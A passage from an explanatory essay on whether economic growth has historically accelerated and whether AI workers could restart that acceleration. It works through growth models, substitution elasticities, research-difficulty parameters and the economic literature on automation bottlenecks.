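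The close agreement among those three numbers is less impressive than it seems. One of them compares two different quantities, the growth of brains and the growth of output. Fitting a sum of four terms to the same data gives a next doubling time of about three weeks, five weeks, one year or four years.

The timing is even less certain. If the current mode lasted until total output had grown by as much as it did under hunting or farming, the next one should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Counting only the growth of each mode's own term in the model gives 2067 or 2075. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) considers the supply of and demand for investment capital, and puts a transition to fast growth about a century and a half away. The abstract of a later version of the growth-modes paper calls the evidence weak, though it shortens the possible doubling time to days.

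Hanson also tested how well the models would have forecast the twentieth century from data up to 1900. The sum of four terms gave a 35-fold rise in output by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. The preferred version gave only a 22-fold rise because it placed the transition to industry in 2060. Its estimate of industry's doubling time hardly changed, and Hanson concludes that the growth rates are more reliable than the dates. The test gives some support to the estimated growth rate of a mode already under way, but it cannot support the rate of a mode that has not begun. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the extrapolation "merely a best guess" at what would follow if the modes keep to a regular pattern.

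### How much anyone knows about ancient growth

Roodman and Hanson disagree about the shape of growth but rely on many of the same guesses. Hanson took his output figures since 10,000 BCE from the economic historian Brad De Long, who took his population figures from Kremer. Kremer had relied on McEvedy and Jones, as Roodman later did. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, which plots doubling times from De Long's series, finds his estimates plausible but does not examine them in depth. According to Garfinkel, Kremer's numbers for 10,000 to 400 BCE go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book. Roodman notes that published estimates of world population rarely differ by more than 30%, but this is partly because their authors copied and adjusted one another's numbers.

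De Long's income figures are also a problem because he estimated early incomes from population growth, using the relation between the two from the early nineteenth century to the Second World War. Faster population growth therefore raises his income estimates, whatever people actually earned. Between the years 1 and 1000, his estimates of income per person rise from $404 to $494, while Maddison's fall from $467 to $453. Roodman's own way of filling the gaps has the opposite fault because it shows world income falling between 1300 and 1400, although historians think that survivors of the Black Death in Europe became better off.

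Garfinkel asked whether these figures, taken at face value, show any acceleration before modern times. He fitted the growth formula to world population from 10,000 BCE to 1700 and obtained a range for B of roughly −0.2 to 0.5, which includes 0, the value for exponential growth. As he added later dates, B became clearly positive only at about 1750. Giving more weight to longer intervals made B positive for most of the period, but that result depended mostly on the single interval from 10,000 to 5000 BCE, when farming began. Without that interval, acceleration was again clear only from the Industrial Revolution.

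A simple calculation with Roodman's series supports the same conclusion. Output grew by about 0.09% a year from 3000 BCE to the year 1, and by about 0.08% a year over the next 1,500 years. On a curve with B = 0.55, average growth should have roughly tripled between those two periods. But the result depends on the starting date. From 10,000 BCE to the year 1, average growth was only 0.04% a year, so growth does seem to have sped up if the first period starts then.

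Christiano prefers comparisons over such long intervals because they depend less on year-to-year noise. Output rose about fivefold between the years 1 and 1700. If it had grown equally fast during the preceding ten thousand years, it would have risen about 13,000-fold, but Roodman's figures show a 49-fold rise. The strength of this evidence for acceleration depends on the accuracy of the estimate for the year 1. If output only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives a 100-fold rise for the earlier period, much closer to the estimates. A population database that Roodman used to weight his observations gives an uncertainty of 75% in either direction for the year 1.

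Christiano therefore accepts that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to show acceleration. He adds that discarding them also removes some of the main evidence against a continuous curve, the slow growth in those centuries. This leaves people closer to what they believed before looking at the data. He still favors continuous acceleration because he believes that a simpler model should start with a higher probability.

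### Archaeological evidence

Archaeology provides population estimates that don't rely on the written guesses. Researchers count human remains, charcoal and other deposits from a region, date them by radiocarbon, and treat the number from each period as a rough measure of population, after correcting for older deposits that have disappeared. In most of the graphs that Garfinkel examined, population surges within a few thousand years and then levels off or falls. The source papers often link the surge to the start of intensive agriculture. Growth during those surges was about as fast as the estimates for the years 1 to 1500, which makes it hard to see a steady acceleration between the two periods.

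Christiano objects that the surges occur at different times in different regions, and that anyone can divide a noisy series into two periods after seeing where it turns. When he simulated continuous growth with random shocks, individual runs looked much like these graphs. He also doubts that deposits track population reliably when people change how they live and what they make, as they do when they take up farming. Garfinkel concedes part of this and gives about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon series are almost useless for choosing between the two views. He worked from published graphs and summary statistics and did no formal analysis of the radiocarbon data. Alex Lintz was preparing a more rigorous study at the time. Roodman, however, likes the radiocarbon evidence more than any other part of the critique, because it suggests that farming brought distinct accelerations in different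 regions.

An earlier draft of Garfinkel's study also discussed genetic estimates of population, but these seem to be of little use because they measure effective population size, which depends on genetic diversity. If a tribe grows rapidly by wiping out its neighbors, the total population can rise while the effective population falls.

Christiano thinks the Chinese population series is the only one of Garfinkel's datasets that could count as evidence on its own, and that even this series is compatible with continuous acceleration, given a reasonable amount of noise. But if random shocks can advance or delay a takeoff by many centuries, a flat stretch of five hundred years cannot refute continuous acceleration, nor can a steep one do much to confirm it.

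### What rejecting B = 1 leaves open

Garfinkel mostly tested whether the growth rate rose in proportion to output, which is the case B = 1. Roodman replied that the test should be whether B is above 0. Growth is hyperbolic for any such value, so rejecting B = 1 would not show that growth wasn't hyperbolic. Roodman's own estimate for GWP also rules out B = 1. Garfinkel agreed that B above 0 was the more important hypothesis and that his document had conflated the two in places.

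His regression up to 1700 is much less decisive about smaller values of B. The range of −0.2 to 0.5 includes steady exponential growth (B = 0), but it also includes B = 0.4, at which the growth rate would multiply by about 2.5 with each tenfold increase in output. The top of the range is close to Roodman's 0.55. The regression therefore shows that the premodern data do not establish acceleration, but it does not rule acceleration out.

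Garfinkel also rightly points out that Roodman's estimate of B for the whole record, 0.55, is compatible with both continuous acceleration and a single break. An economy with no growth before 1700 and steady growth of 2% a year afterwards would have only one jump, but fitting the growth formula to its whole history would still produce a B clearly above 0, because growth is higher when output is higher. Any lasting increase in the growth rate has this effect. Roodman's date-by-date test is better evidence on this point, and it supports a break around the nineteenth century. Roodman accepts that growth accelerations "may be best seen as episodic."

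### The Industrial Revolution as a one-off transition

Those who believe in a break need to explain what changed. Garfinkel cites the economic historian Robert Allen, whose explanation begins with expanding trade. Trade raised wages in England, and high wages made labor-saving machines worth inventing. England also had cheap coal to run the machines and enough literate and numerate people to develop them. Once machines and organized research became profitable, they supported each other, and growth that had depended on trade came to depend on invention. Other countries then adopted the new technology. In such an account, the growth rate can rise greatly over two or three centuries even if it rose little before, and it need not rise again.

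Garfinkel takes this kind of account seriously partly because the Industrial Revolution was so local. Most of the key inventions came from Britain, while China, with perhaps thirty times as many people, made little technical progress in the same period. This fits poorly with Kremer's theory, in which more people mean more inventors. Differences between modern countries also show that factors other than a small population can greatly slow growth. Garfinkel estimates that South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of their history. If bad institutions can slow one country this much, perhaps similar obstacles once slowed every country, and their removal produced a jump in growth.

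A commenter in the same discussion argued that China might have industrialized within a few centuries of Europe, a short delay in a ten-thousand-year record. China's population more than doubled between 1700 and 1800, which could be a sign that growth was accelerating there too. Garfinkel answered that the increase came largely from maize and potatoes, American crops that grew on land unsuitable for rice or wheat. By one set of estimates, China's industrial sector shrank by half between 1600 and 1840 and income per person fell by about a quarter. The commenter accepted that the surge looked temporary but still thought China would probably have been innovating and growing quickly again within 500 or 1,000 years, a claim that no evidence from the period could settle.

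The better data since 1500 do not settle the dispute either. Growth rose over more than four centuries, and Christiano thinks this fits three separate exponentials terribly but follows naturally from continuous acceleration. But a transition between eras can be gradual, and Garfinkel sees no reason why the one from farming to industry should look like a sum of exponentials, especially when new methods spread unevenly around the world. He also suspects that the arrival of American crops in Europe and Asia gave growth after 1500 an unusual boost. Besides the staircase, he considers a pattern in which growth slowed within each era until a breakthrough raised it again. He finds a third pattern most likely, in which growth was irregular within each era but stayed below a rough upper limit.

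World totals may also hide changes in individual sectors. The economic historian Anton Howes points out in the same discussion that a spectacular improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have affected total output, because most of the economy was agricultural. So innovation could have been speeding up for centuries before it showed in GWP. Or a new, faster process could have begun in one small sector and looked gradual in the total only because that sector took so long to become large.

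The record rules out a single growth rate for all of history and clearly shows that growth rose greatly between 1500 and the mid-twentieth century. It cannot show whether growth was already rising in the thousands of years between the spread of farming and 1500. Even a perfect record of those years would not rule out further acceleration. In Hanson's preferred model of growth as a series of jumps, output doubled about nine times under hunting and nearly eight times under farming, and each transition doubled the growth rate seven or eight times. A smooth curve through these jumps would have a B of about 0.9, higher than Roodman's. But in the jump model nothing makes growth rise between transitions, so growth of 3% a year could continue for a long time, until a new way of producing things replaced industry.

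## How could AI workers restart the acceleration?

Higher output once led to more researchers because more food led to more births. The demographic transition ended that link, but AI workers would create a new one. A company could spend money on computers, run more copies of a system that does research, and use the profits from its discoveries to buy more computers. Davidson regards this as the old ideas feedback loop with AI systems in place of people: ideas raise output, output buys AI systems, and the systems find more ideas.

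This argument doesn't depend on fitting a particular curve to ancient history, because models that economists built to explain steady growth since 1900 also tend to predict acceleration once money can buy workers. It requires AI that can replace people in most jobs, including scientific research, starting businesses and running factories. It would apply equally to any other technology that multiplied workers quickly, and Davidson mentions artificial wombs and computer emulations of human brains.

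### Laptops and workers

Machines have been taking over human tasks for two centuries, and per-person growth in the richest countries has stayed near 2% a year. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, uses laptops to explain why AI workers might be different. Giving a billion excellent laptops to the people who could use them best would raise output. Another billion would help somewhat less. After ten billion, the next billion would make almost no difference, because a laptop needs a person to use it and the number of people is limited. But if manufacturers could also produce AI systems able to do anything a person can do with a laptop, the number of people would no longer limit the number of users.

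Economists describe this difference with the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily machines can take the place of labor. A common formula combines machines K and labor L into a single input:

F = (0.4·K^ρ + 0.6·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weights of 0.4 and 0.6 roughly match the shares of income that now go to capital and labor. The table keeps labor fixed at 1 and adds machines.

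| Machines | Combined input, σ = 0.5 | Combined input, σ = 2 | Combined input, perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.56 | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 1.66 | 21 | 41 |
| 10,000 | 1.67 | 1,650 | 4,001 |

With σ at 0.5, the input never exceeds 1.67, however many machines people build. Any other σ below 1 also sets a ceiling, which rises as σ approaches 1. With σ above 1, there is no ceiling. This doesn't require machines to be perfect replacements for workers, as long as some number of machines, perhaps a very large one, can replace any given worker. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 for σ in the United States. On these figures, machines in the present economy still complement workers more than they replace them, which would explain why past automation did not restart the acceleration.

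### The Duplicator

In *The Duplicator* (2021), a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky asks what would happen if people could copy themselves. His thought experiment leaves out computers and uses a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that turns one person into two identical people. The copy begins as an adult with everything the original knows. Anyone can make as many copies as they like, though each one costs something.

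Some of the gain would come from copying people whose time is scarce. Copies of Google's chief executive could work at every level of the company, and copies of a leading biologist could run all the experiments she has no time for. But the feedback between people and ideas matters more. Children take years to raise and use up much of their parents' time, and parents may prefer to spend their income on something else. The Duplicator could turn output into adult researchers at once.

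In Karnofsky's worked example, 100 people produce 100 units in the first year. Making one copy of a person takes 10 units, and the 100 people's ideas raise productivity by 5%. The table continues the example, assuming that the rate of improvement stays proportional to the number of people. It also shows what happens if either copying or invention is missing.

| Year | Output with copies and new ideas | Output with copies only | Output with new ideas only |
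|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 189 | 146 | 122 |
| 10 | 607 | 236 | 155 |
| 15 | 6,400 | 380 | 198 |
| 18 | 400,000 | 505 | 229 |

Copying AI workers alone gives steady growth of 10% a year, and new ideas alone give 5%. Together they make growth accelerate, because each new idea lets everyone pay for copies faster and each copy produces more ideas. For the first ten years, this looks much like ordinary fast growth.

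Karnofsky thinks a real Duplicator could make the economy double every year or even every month before it reached physical limits. His example cannot support those figures, because in it all output goes into making copies and discovery never gets harder. He acknowledges in a footnote that ideas may become harder to find. Progress would then speed up only if the number of people grew faster than the difficulty of finding ideas, and a growth model is needed to work out whether it would.

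### Why harder discovery need not stop it

The standard equation for research is

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^φ

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how much it improves in a year, R is the amount of research, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is 1 if twice as many researchers find twice as much in a year, and less than 1 if they get in each other's way. The exponent φ measures how earlier discoveries affect later ones. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

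growth rate of A = δ · R^λ / A^(1−φ)

This is the formula Kremer took from Charles Jones, with 1 − φ in place of d, so discovery gets harder whenever φ is below 1.

Suppose first that research grows only with population, at rate n. The top of the fraction then grows at λn. If technology grows more slowly than λn/(1−φ), the top outpaces the bottom and technology speeds up. If it grows faster than that, it slows down. It therefore settles at

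growth rate of A = λn/(1−φ)

The economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors used about 80 years of American data to estimate how quickly ideas were getting harder to find. Davidson derives φ = −2.1 from their work, taking λ as 1, so 1 − φ is 3.1. Each time technology doubles, sustaining the same percentage growth rate therefore takes 2^3.1, or nearly nine, times as many researchers. If the number of researchers grew by 1% a year, technology would grow by 1/3.1, or 0.32%, a year. Steady growth in the number of researchers would thus sustain progress without accelerating it.

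Now let money buy workers. Write X for the combined stock of AI workers and machines, and suppose that output is proportional to it:

Y = A · X

If a fixed share s of output buys more X, then X grows by s·A·X a year, so

growth rate of X = s · A

For example, if $100 worth of X produces $50 of output a year and its owners reinvest a fifth of that, X grows by 10% a year. If research uses a fixed share of X, it also grows by 10%. This resembles the previous case with n = 10%, except that n now rises, because better technology makes each dollar of X more productive. X therefore grows faster, and so does research.

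A little algebra shows how strong this effect is. Suppose that A rises as X^m, so that A grows m times as fast as X, at the rate m·s·A. The research equation says that A grows in proportion to X^λ/A^(1−φ). For both to hold, A^(2−φ) must be proportional to X^λ, which makes m equal to λ/(2−φ). Since the growth rate of X is s·A,

growth rate of X ∝ X^(λ/(2−φ))

The exponent is positive for every φ below 1, so in this model harder discovery weakens the acceleration but never ends it. With λ = 1 and 1 − φ = 3.1, the exponent is 1/4.1, or about 0.244, so doubling X raises its growth rate by 18%. A hyperbolic formula reaches infinity after 1/(B·g) years, so a stock that starts out growing by 10% a year gets there after 1/(0.244 × 0.10), or about 41 years.

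| Years from start | Growth of X (% a year) | Growth of output (% a year) | X, as a multiple of the start | Technology, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 13 | 16 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 20 | 24 | 16 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 37 | 46 | 220 | 3.7 |
| 40 | 410 | 510 | 4.1 million | 41 |

Output growth passes 30% after about 24 years, when there is 37 times as much X as at the start and technology is 2.4 times as good. Growth becomes explosive long before the absurd values in the last row, and it doesn't require miraculous technology.

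The feedback in this example is weaker than in Roodman's fit to the historical record. Its exponent B, expressed in terms of output, is about 0.2, compared with his 0.55. The example leads to explosive growth within decades mainly because it starts from 10% growth, which no large economy has sustained for long. Starting from 5%, the formula takes 82 years to diverge. How hard discovery gets matters about as much. With Kremer's value of 0.6 in place of 3.1, the formula diverges after 16 years when growth starts at 10%.

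The calculation also assumes that technology is already improving by 2.4% a year at the start, as the accelerating path requires. If that rate started at 1%, divergence would take about 48 years. It would take even longer once depreciation is included, because some investment would only replace worn-out equipment.

### How much has to be automated

The equation Y = A·X assumes that everything production needs can be multiplied with money. Davidson relaxed this assumption in several models. In one of them, land or some other fixed resource accounts for part of both production and research, people do some of the work, and accumulable inputs have a combined exponent of α. Growth then accelerates if

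α/(1−α) > 1 − φ

With full automation and a tenth of production depending on the fixed resource, α is 0.9 and the left side is 9, well above 3.1. At the present capital share of about 0.4, the left side is only 0.67. The condition holds once α exceeds roughly three quarters, so by this formula AI could take over many tasks without causing lasting acceleration. Davidson gives the exact threshold limited weight because it disappears in models where σ can differ from 1.

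Erdil and Besiroglu reach a similar result. In their model, research uses output directly and depends on no fixed resource of its own, which lowers the threshold for α to about 0.68. Both their threshold and Davidson's rest on the estimates by Bloom and co-authors, so they are not independent evidence. But if land took a third of production, the share that Kremer called generous, α would be 0.67, just below the threshold, and growth would not accelerate. Other inputs that people cannot increase would cause the same problem.

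These models also suggest why the acceleration stopped. Davidson compares estimates of φ from 0.5, which fits the past ten thousand years, to about −2, which fits the twentieth century. He finds that throughout this range, growth accelerates if output can be used to add workers and stays exponential if the workforce grows independently of output. He therefore attributes the end of the acceleration more to the demographic transition than to the growing difficulty of research. But this conclusion comes from models, and no modern economy has been able to expand its workforce by spending money. Erdil and Besiroglu similarly warn that forecasts of explosive growth apply economic models outside the conditions in which they have been tested.

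### How fast the number of AI workers could grow

Reproduction limits how quickly a human workforce can grow. Erdil and Besiroglu put the long-run maximum at around 3% a year and think this limit explains why no economy has sustained much faster growth. For AI workers, the limit would depend on their cost and the share of its output that a society invested.

To estimate it, they used a model in which technology never improves. Labor contributes 70% of production and capital the other 30%, and investment can buy either AI workers or ordinary capital. With American figures for the capital stock and labor force, growth exceeds 30% a year if

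cost of one AI worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where s is the share of output that the economy saves. For the cost, they started from an estimate by the researcher Joseph Carlsmith that the human brain performs the equivalent of about 10^15 computer operations a second. At 2023 hardware prices this came to roughly $15,000 per worker, which the formula allows if saving is at least 20% of output. Western countries have often saved that much, and several East Asian countries have saved far more.

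In this model, growth is proportional to the saving rate and to the cost of a worker raised to the power −0.7. With saving at 20%, an AI worker costing $150,000 would give growth of only 6% a year, and one costing $1,500 would give 150%. Carlsmith's estimates of how many operations a second the brain performs are uncertain by at least a factor of ten, so the result could be anything from a strong boom to an economy that more than doubles every year. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices if the brain performs 10^16 operations a second. They expect cheaper hardware to make up the difference, because hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years. At that pace, a tenfold fall takes a little over eight years.

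The brain comparison may instead overstate the cost of an AI worker. AI developers could train a system once and copy it everywhere, choosing the best performer each time, and software might eventually need fewer operations than a brain for the same work. But the $15,000 covers computing and not robot bodies, and industrial robots for tasks such as spot welding cost around $100,000 each. A rush to buy chips would also raise their price. The basic calculation neglects wear too, although its price for computing assumes that a chip lasts three years. If workers and capital wore out at 30% a year, the economy would need to save about 40% of its output, which seems closer to the right requirement for AI workers made of chips.

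Erdil and Besiroglu also estimated that the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the American labor force. Even perfect software would therefore have added only modestly to the world's labor at first. The economic effect would have depended on how fast factories could make more chips.

Spending more on chips is one way to add AI workers. Davidson notes that AI researchers could also design better chips and find ways to run AI systems with less computing, and that these gains multiply. If spending on computers doubles, a dollar buys twice as much computing, and each worker needs half as much, the number of workers rises eightfold. An earlier model by Robin Hanson, which Davidson summarizes, assumed that computers would keep doubling in productivity every two years. In the model, economic growth rose from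 4.3% a year to 45% when computers took over all human labor.

Treating AI workers as a larger population is a problem because, in these models, they add no consumers. When the human population doubles, so does the number of consumers, and gross world product (GWP) can double even if each person consumes no more than before. With AI workers, people or investors must want all the extra output. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that raising everyone in a country to the standard of living of its richest residents would multiply output many times over without any new technology. Investment also counts as output, so GWP would grow while AI workers were building chip factories. But a long expansion would have to offer people better goods as well as more of them, and Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this would be much harder if AI did little to speed up research.

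Erdil and Besiroglu's remaining argument for explosive growth doesn't require lasting feedback. Suppose AI makes 90% of tasks almost free, people and machines move to the other 10%, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5. Output would then rise a hundredfold. If this took less than about 17 years, growth would average more than 30% a year and then fall back. The hundredfold figure assumes practically unlimited AI labor for the automated tasks, and 100 million simulated workers would have fallen far short of that. They rightly consider this argument weaker than their other two.

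### Automating production, research and AI development

Forecasts of explosive growth often combine three claims: that AI will automate production, that it will automate research in general, and that it will improve AI itself. Any one of these could happen without the others, and each would affect growth differently.

If AI automates production but people still do the research, the growth rate of X is still s·A. If technology stayed fixed, growth would be fast but steady. If technology improved by 2% a year, growth that began at 10% would reach 20% after about 35 years and keep rising, but output would never become infinite. In a review of the economics of full automation, the economists Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone, so that machines can make more machines, would dramatically raise growth in a wide range of models.

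Automating research alone is less certain to restart the acceleration. If people still produce all the goods, more research makes each worker more productive but does not add workers. Davidson discusses a model of this kind by the economist Philippe Aghion and two co-authors, in which growth rises without limit if φ is above 0 and declines if φ is below 0. With φ at −2.1 and a constant human workforce, output would rise in nearly a straight line, so its percentage growth would fall toward zero. Growth could still get a large temporary boost as AI took over research. Davidson's main reply is that automated researchers could also work on automating production. That is plausible, but it amounts to predicting that automating research will lead to automating production.

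AI that improves AI could create a feedback loop within a single industry. Suppose the number of chips is fixed and software efficiency S determines how many AI researchers they can run. Research is then proportional to S, and the same equation becomes

growth rate of S ∝ S^(λ+φ−1)

With λ = 1, progress accelerates if φ is above 0. The economy-wide value of −2.1 is far below that, but Davidson cites estimates of 0.8 for computer hardware and 0.85 for machine-learning software. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, similarly concludes that software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. If so, fully automated AI development could produce far more capable systems within months on the same chips.

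The software estimates come from years in which researchers' computing power grew every year. Some of the progress credited to research may have come from the extra computing, in which case research on a fixed number of chips would achieve less. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) likewise warns that limited computing and data could slow software progress. Forethought's researchers are divided on whether better software alone could sustain accelerating progress, and their *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance at about 50%. It gives about 65% for better chip designs alone and 80% for producing more chips. These figures are judgments, not measurements, but their ranking fits the equations, because a feedback loop that can add chips depends less on discovery than one that relies entirely on better software.

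The equations treat the AI research workforce as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers could always match a strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls this assumption implausible for AI research, because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better work than Alec Radford, one of the field's leading researchers. Its model therefore separates efficiency, which works like population growth among the automated researchers, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Running twice as many copies on the same chips improves only efficiency, and even a million copies may be unable to choose promising experiments if a single copy can't.

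In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish three terms that people often use interchangeably. AI research is automatable when AI can do it as well as people at the same cost. An acceleration is self-sustaining when AI progress speeds up with no growth in human labor or computing power. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the still stronger claim that capabilities reach infinity in finite time. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably cause an intelligence explosion. In the paper's models it might not, because each improvement could be harder to find than the last.

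Under their condition, acceleration sustains itself only if two effects add up to more than 1. These are φ, the effect of existing software on further discovery, and the help that better AI gives to AI research. In a rough calibration, each one-point gain on a broad index of AI capabilities would have to raise research productivity by 15% to meet this condition. They estimate that the actual figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared, though it is rising.

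Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making AI training more efficient, from the broad ones that most economic work requires. A feedback loop in AI development might accelerate only the narrow capabilities. For GWP to grow explosively, the resulting AI systems would have to design drugs, run factories and do many other tasks that AI developers' own tests may not measure. Faster AI progress would have to reach the rest of the economy through one of the other two kinds of automation.

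*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines these routes in one model. Research in one sector raises the productivity of research in others, as when better chips help software developers, and higher output funds more research in every sector. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedbacks together outweigh the growing difficulty of discovery, so fast progress in one sector can make up for slower progress in others. In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, full automation of software research and only 5% automation in other sectors led to infinite output within six years.

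That is far sooner than the 41 years in the simple model, probably because the simulation separates software from sectors in which ideas are much harder to find. Treating technology as a single quantity averages across the whole economy, which can hide a small sector where research produces rapid progress. Davidson and colleagues' result depends on that sector's progress spreading to the rest. They find that bottlenecks do not overturn the result, provided automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough.

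## What could stop AI from speeding growth up?

In the models that produce explosive growth, investment can multiply the supply of nearly everything that production and research need. Most objections point to something whose supply investment can't multiply, or can multiply only slowly. Some of these obstacles would prevent acceleration. Others would delay it, or end it once output had grown by some large factor, though growth could still be explosive until then.

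### Land, energy and other fixed inputs

Suppose that land, or another input whose supply is fixed, has an output share γ. If X is the combined stock of AI workers and machines and A is the level of technology, then

Y = A · X^(1−γ)

Doubling X now less than doubles output. For X to keep growing at the same percentage rate, output has to double too, so technology must improve by a factor of 2^γ. If research doubles along with X, it can keep technology growing at the same rate until technology has improved by a factor of 2^(λ/(1−φ)). Here λ measures how much extra researchers add, and 1−φ how quickly discovery gets harder. Growth therefore accelerates only if

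γ < λ/(1−φ)

This condition underlies Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold of 0.68 for the share of inputs that money can multiply, which leaves a share of about 0.32 for those it cannot (γ). If γ is 0.1, each doubling of X requires technology to improve by 7%, and research can improve it by 25%. If γ is 1/3, each doubling requires a 26% improvement, slightly more than research can supply, so growth slowly fades.

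A fixed input can also cause a long delay well below this limit. The table starts with X growing by 10% a year and uses the same research values.

| Share of fixed inputs, γ | Change in X's growth rate each time X doubles | Years for that rate to reach 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +18% | 27 |
| 0.1 | +12% | 40 |
| 0.2 | +7% | 72 |
| 0.3 | +1% | 390 |
| 0.4 | −4% | never |

The formula holds γ constant, but land's share of output may not stay as low as it is today. If machines need land to be useful, then as machines multiply, land will become scarcer relative to them and its share will rise.

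Erdil and Besiroglu reply that land and energy leave a lot of room for growth. Cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometers of habitable land, and sunlight brings roughly a thousand times as much energy as people use. Even if output could grow only in proportion to built-up land, it could still grow about 67-fold, enough for 16 years of growth at 30%. Growth could slow before reaching these limits if people can't build on the land and collect the energy fast enough.

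They also make a cruder historical estimate. Growth sped up about thirtyfold after the start of farming before one obstacle, slow human reproduction, stopped the acceleration. From this they calculate a 40% chance that another obstacle appears before growth speeds up tenfold again. They lower the figure to between 10% and 33% because they think production depends less on fixed inputs than the condition allows. Because the estimate is based on only one past obstacle, it is weak evidence either way.

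Using up a resource can do more damage than running short of land. In Roodman's simulation of depletion, sunlight slowly replenishes natural resources. At first these resources brought the takeoff forward by about a thousand years, but the takeoff then consumed them much faster than the sun could restore them, and output collapsed almost as suddenly as it had risen. Roodman hopes this is unrealistic. In the simulation, each unit of output always does the same damage, so nobody switches to a cleaner fuel when the damage becomes obvious. This kind of depletion would not prevent acceleration, but it could make the end of a boom much worse than a return to slow growth.

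### Tasks that still need people

In a hypothetical economy, 100 people are spread evenly over ten tasks, and every product needs all ten in equal amounts. If machines take over nine of the tasks at no cost, all 100 people can work on the tenth, and output rises tenfold. Output then can't rise further until someone speeds up the tenth task, however good the machines become at the other nine. If the 90 displaced workers can't do the tenth task, output doesn't rise at all.

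Real products allow some substitution between tasks, and the elasticity of substitution σ measures how much. The next table shows the factor by which output would increase if machines could do an unlimited amount of some tasks.

| σ | Half of tasks, workers stay put | Half of tasks, workers move | 90% of tasks, workers stay put | 90% of tasks, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
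| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.67 | 4 | 8 | 100 | 1,000 |

The tenfold limit applies strictly only when tasks come in fixed proportions. With some substitution, the ceiling can be far higher.

This arithmetic explains much of a disagreement between Davidson and the economist Benjamin Jones, who reviewed Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy. Jones calculated that infinitely productive AI in half of all tasks would raise income per person by only 50%. Davidson replied that output would quadruple. His figure assumes σ = 2/3, while Jones's implies a σ of about 0.37. Both calculations assume that displaced workers don't move to the remaining tasks. If they did, output would be twice as high in each case.

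Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the tasks that hold back production "weak links". Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so if σ is 0.5, unlimited free software would make the country only about 2% richer. If σ is 0.3, unlimited automation of half of all paid labor, roughly the work that can be done remotely on a computer, would raise output by less than a fifth. Both estimates assume that displaced workers don't move to other tasks. If all the inputs used in the automated tasks could move to the remaining ones, automating half of paid labor would raise output by nearly 80%.

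To forecast growth, Jones and Tonetti first estimated how much past automation had contributed. They had ChatGPT list the tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken over each one over the decades, a step they call "heroic". They found that machines had improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people at theirs. If automation had stopped in 1950 while existing machines kept improving, American private business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's judgments. Halving its estimated rate of automation cuts the gap between machines' and people's annual improvement in private business from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

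Jones and Tonetti then modeled automation that speeds up research, which in turn speeds up automation. If machines improve at the historical pace of private business, annual growth in income per person reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must still do some essential tasks. If people must do 3% of tasks forever, growth eventually falls toward 0.5%, the pace at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. If machines improve at the slower, historical pace, though, income follows almost the same path for 75 years whether or not machines can ever do the last tasks.

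*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of matrix inversion, which computers do at enormous speed, though a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones argues that growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of such weak links, which delays the large gains. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from his work, but accepts that AI itself will continue to improve very rapidly.

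A delay of this kind can end abruptly. If σ is 0.5, displaced workers can move to the remaining tasks, and machines take over another 1% of all tasks every year, output rises by 2% in the first year. When people do only a tenth of tasks, the same step raises output by 23%, and when they do only a twentieth, by 56%. Erdil and Besiroglu argue from this pattern that even slow automation could end in explosive growth if machines can eventually do every task. So weak links are a good reason to expect ordinary growth only while many tasks still need people.

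In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects that ideas in Jones and Tonetti's model improve machines at every task at once, whereas real companies would aim their research at whichever task was limiting them most. Coey adds that the model lacks AI workers whose number grows with investment and does not separate ideas about AI from other ideas, but admits that suggesting such changes is far easier than building a model with them. The model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues includes part of what is missing, since it treats software as a separate sector.

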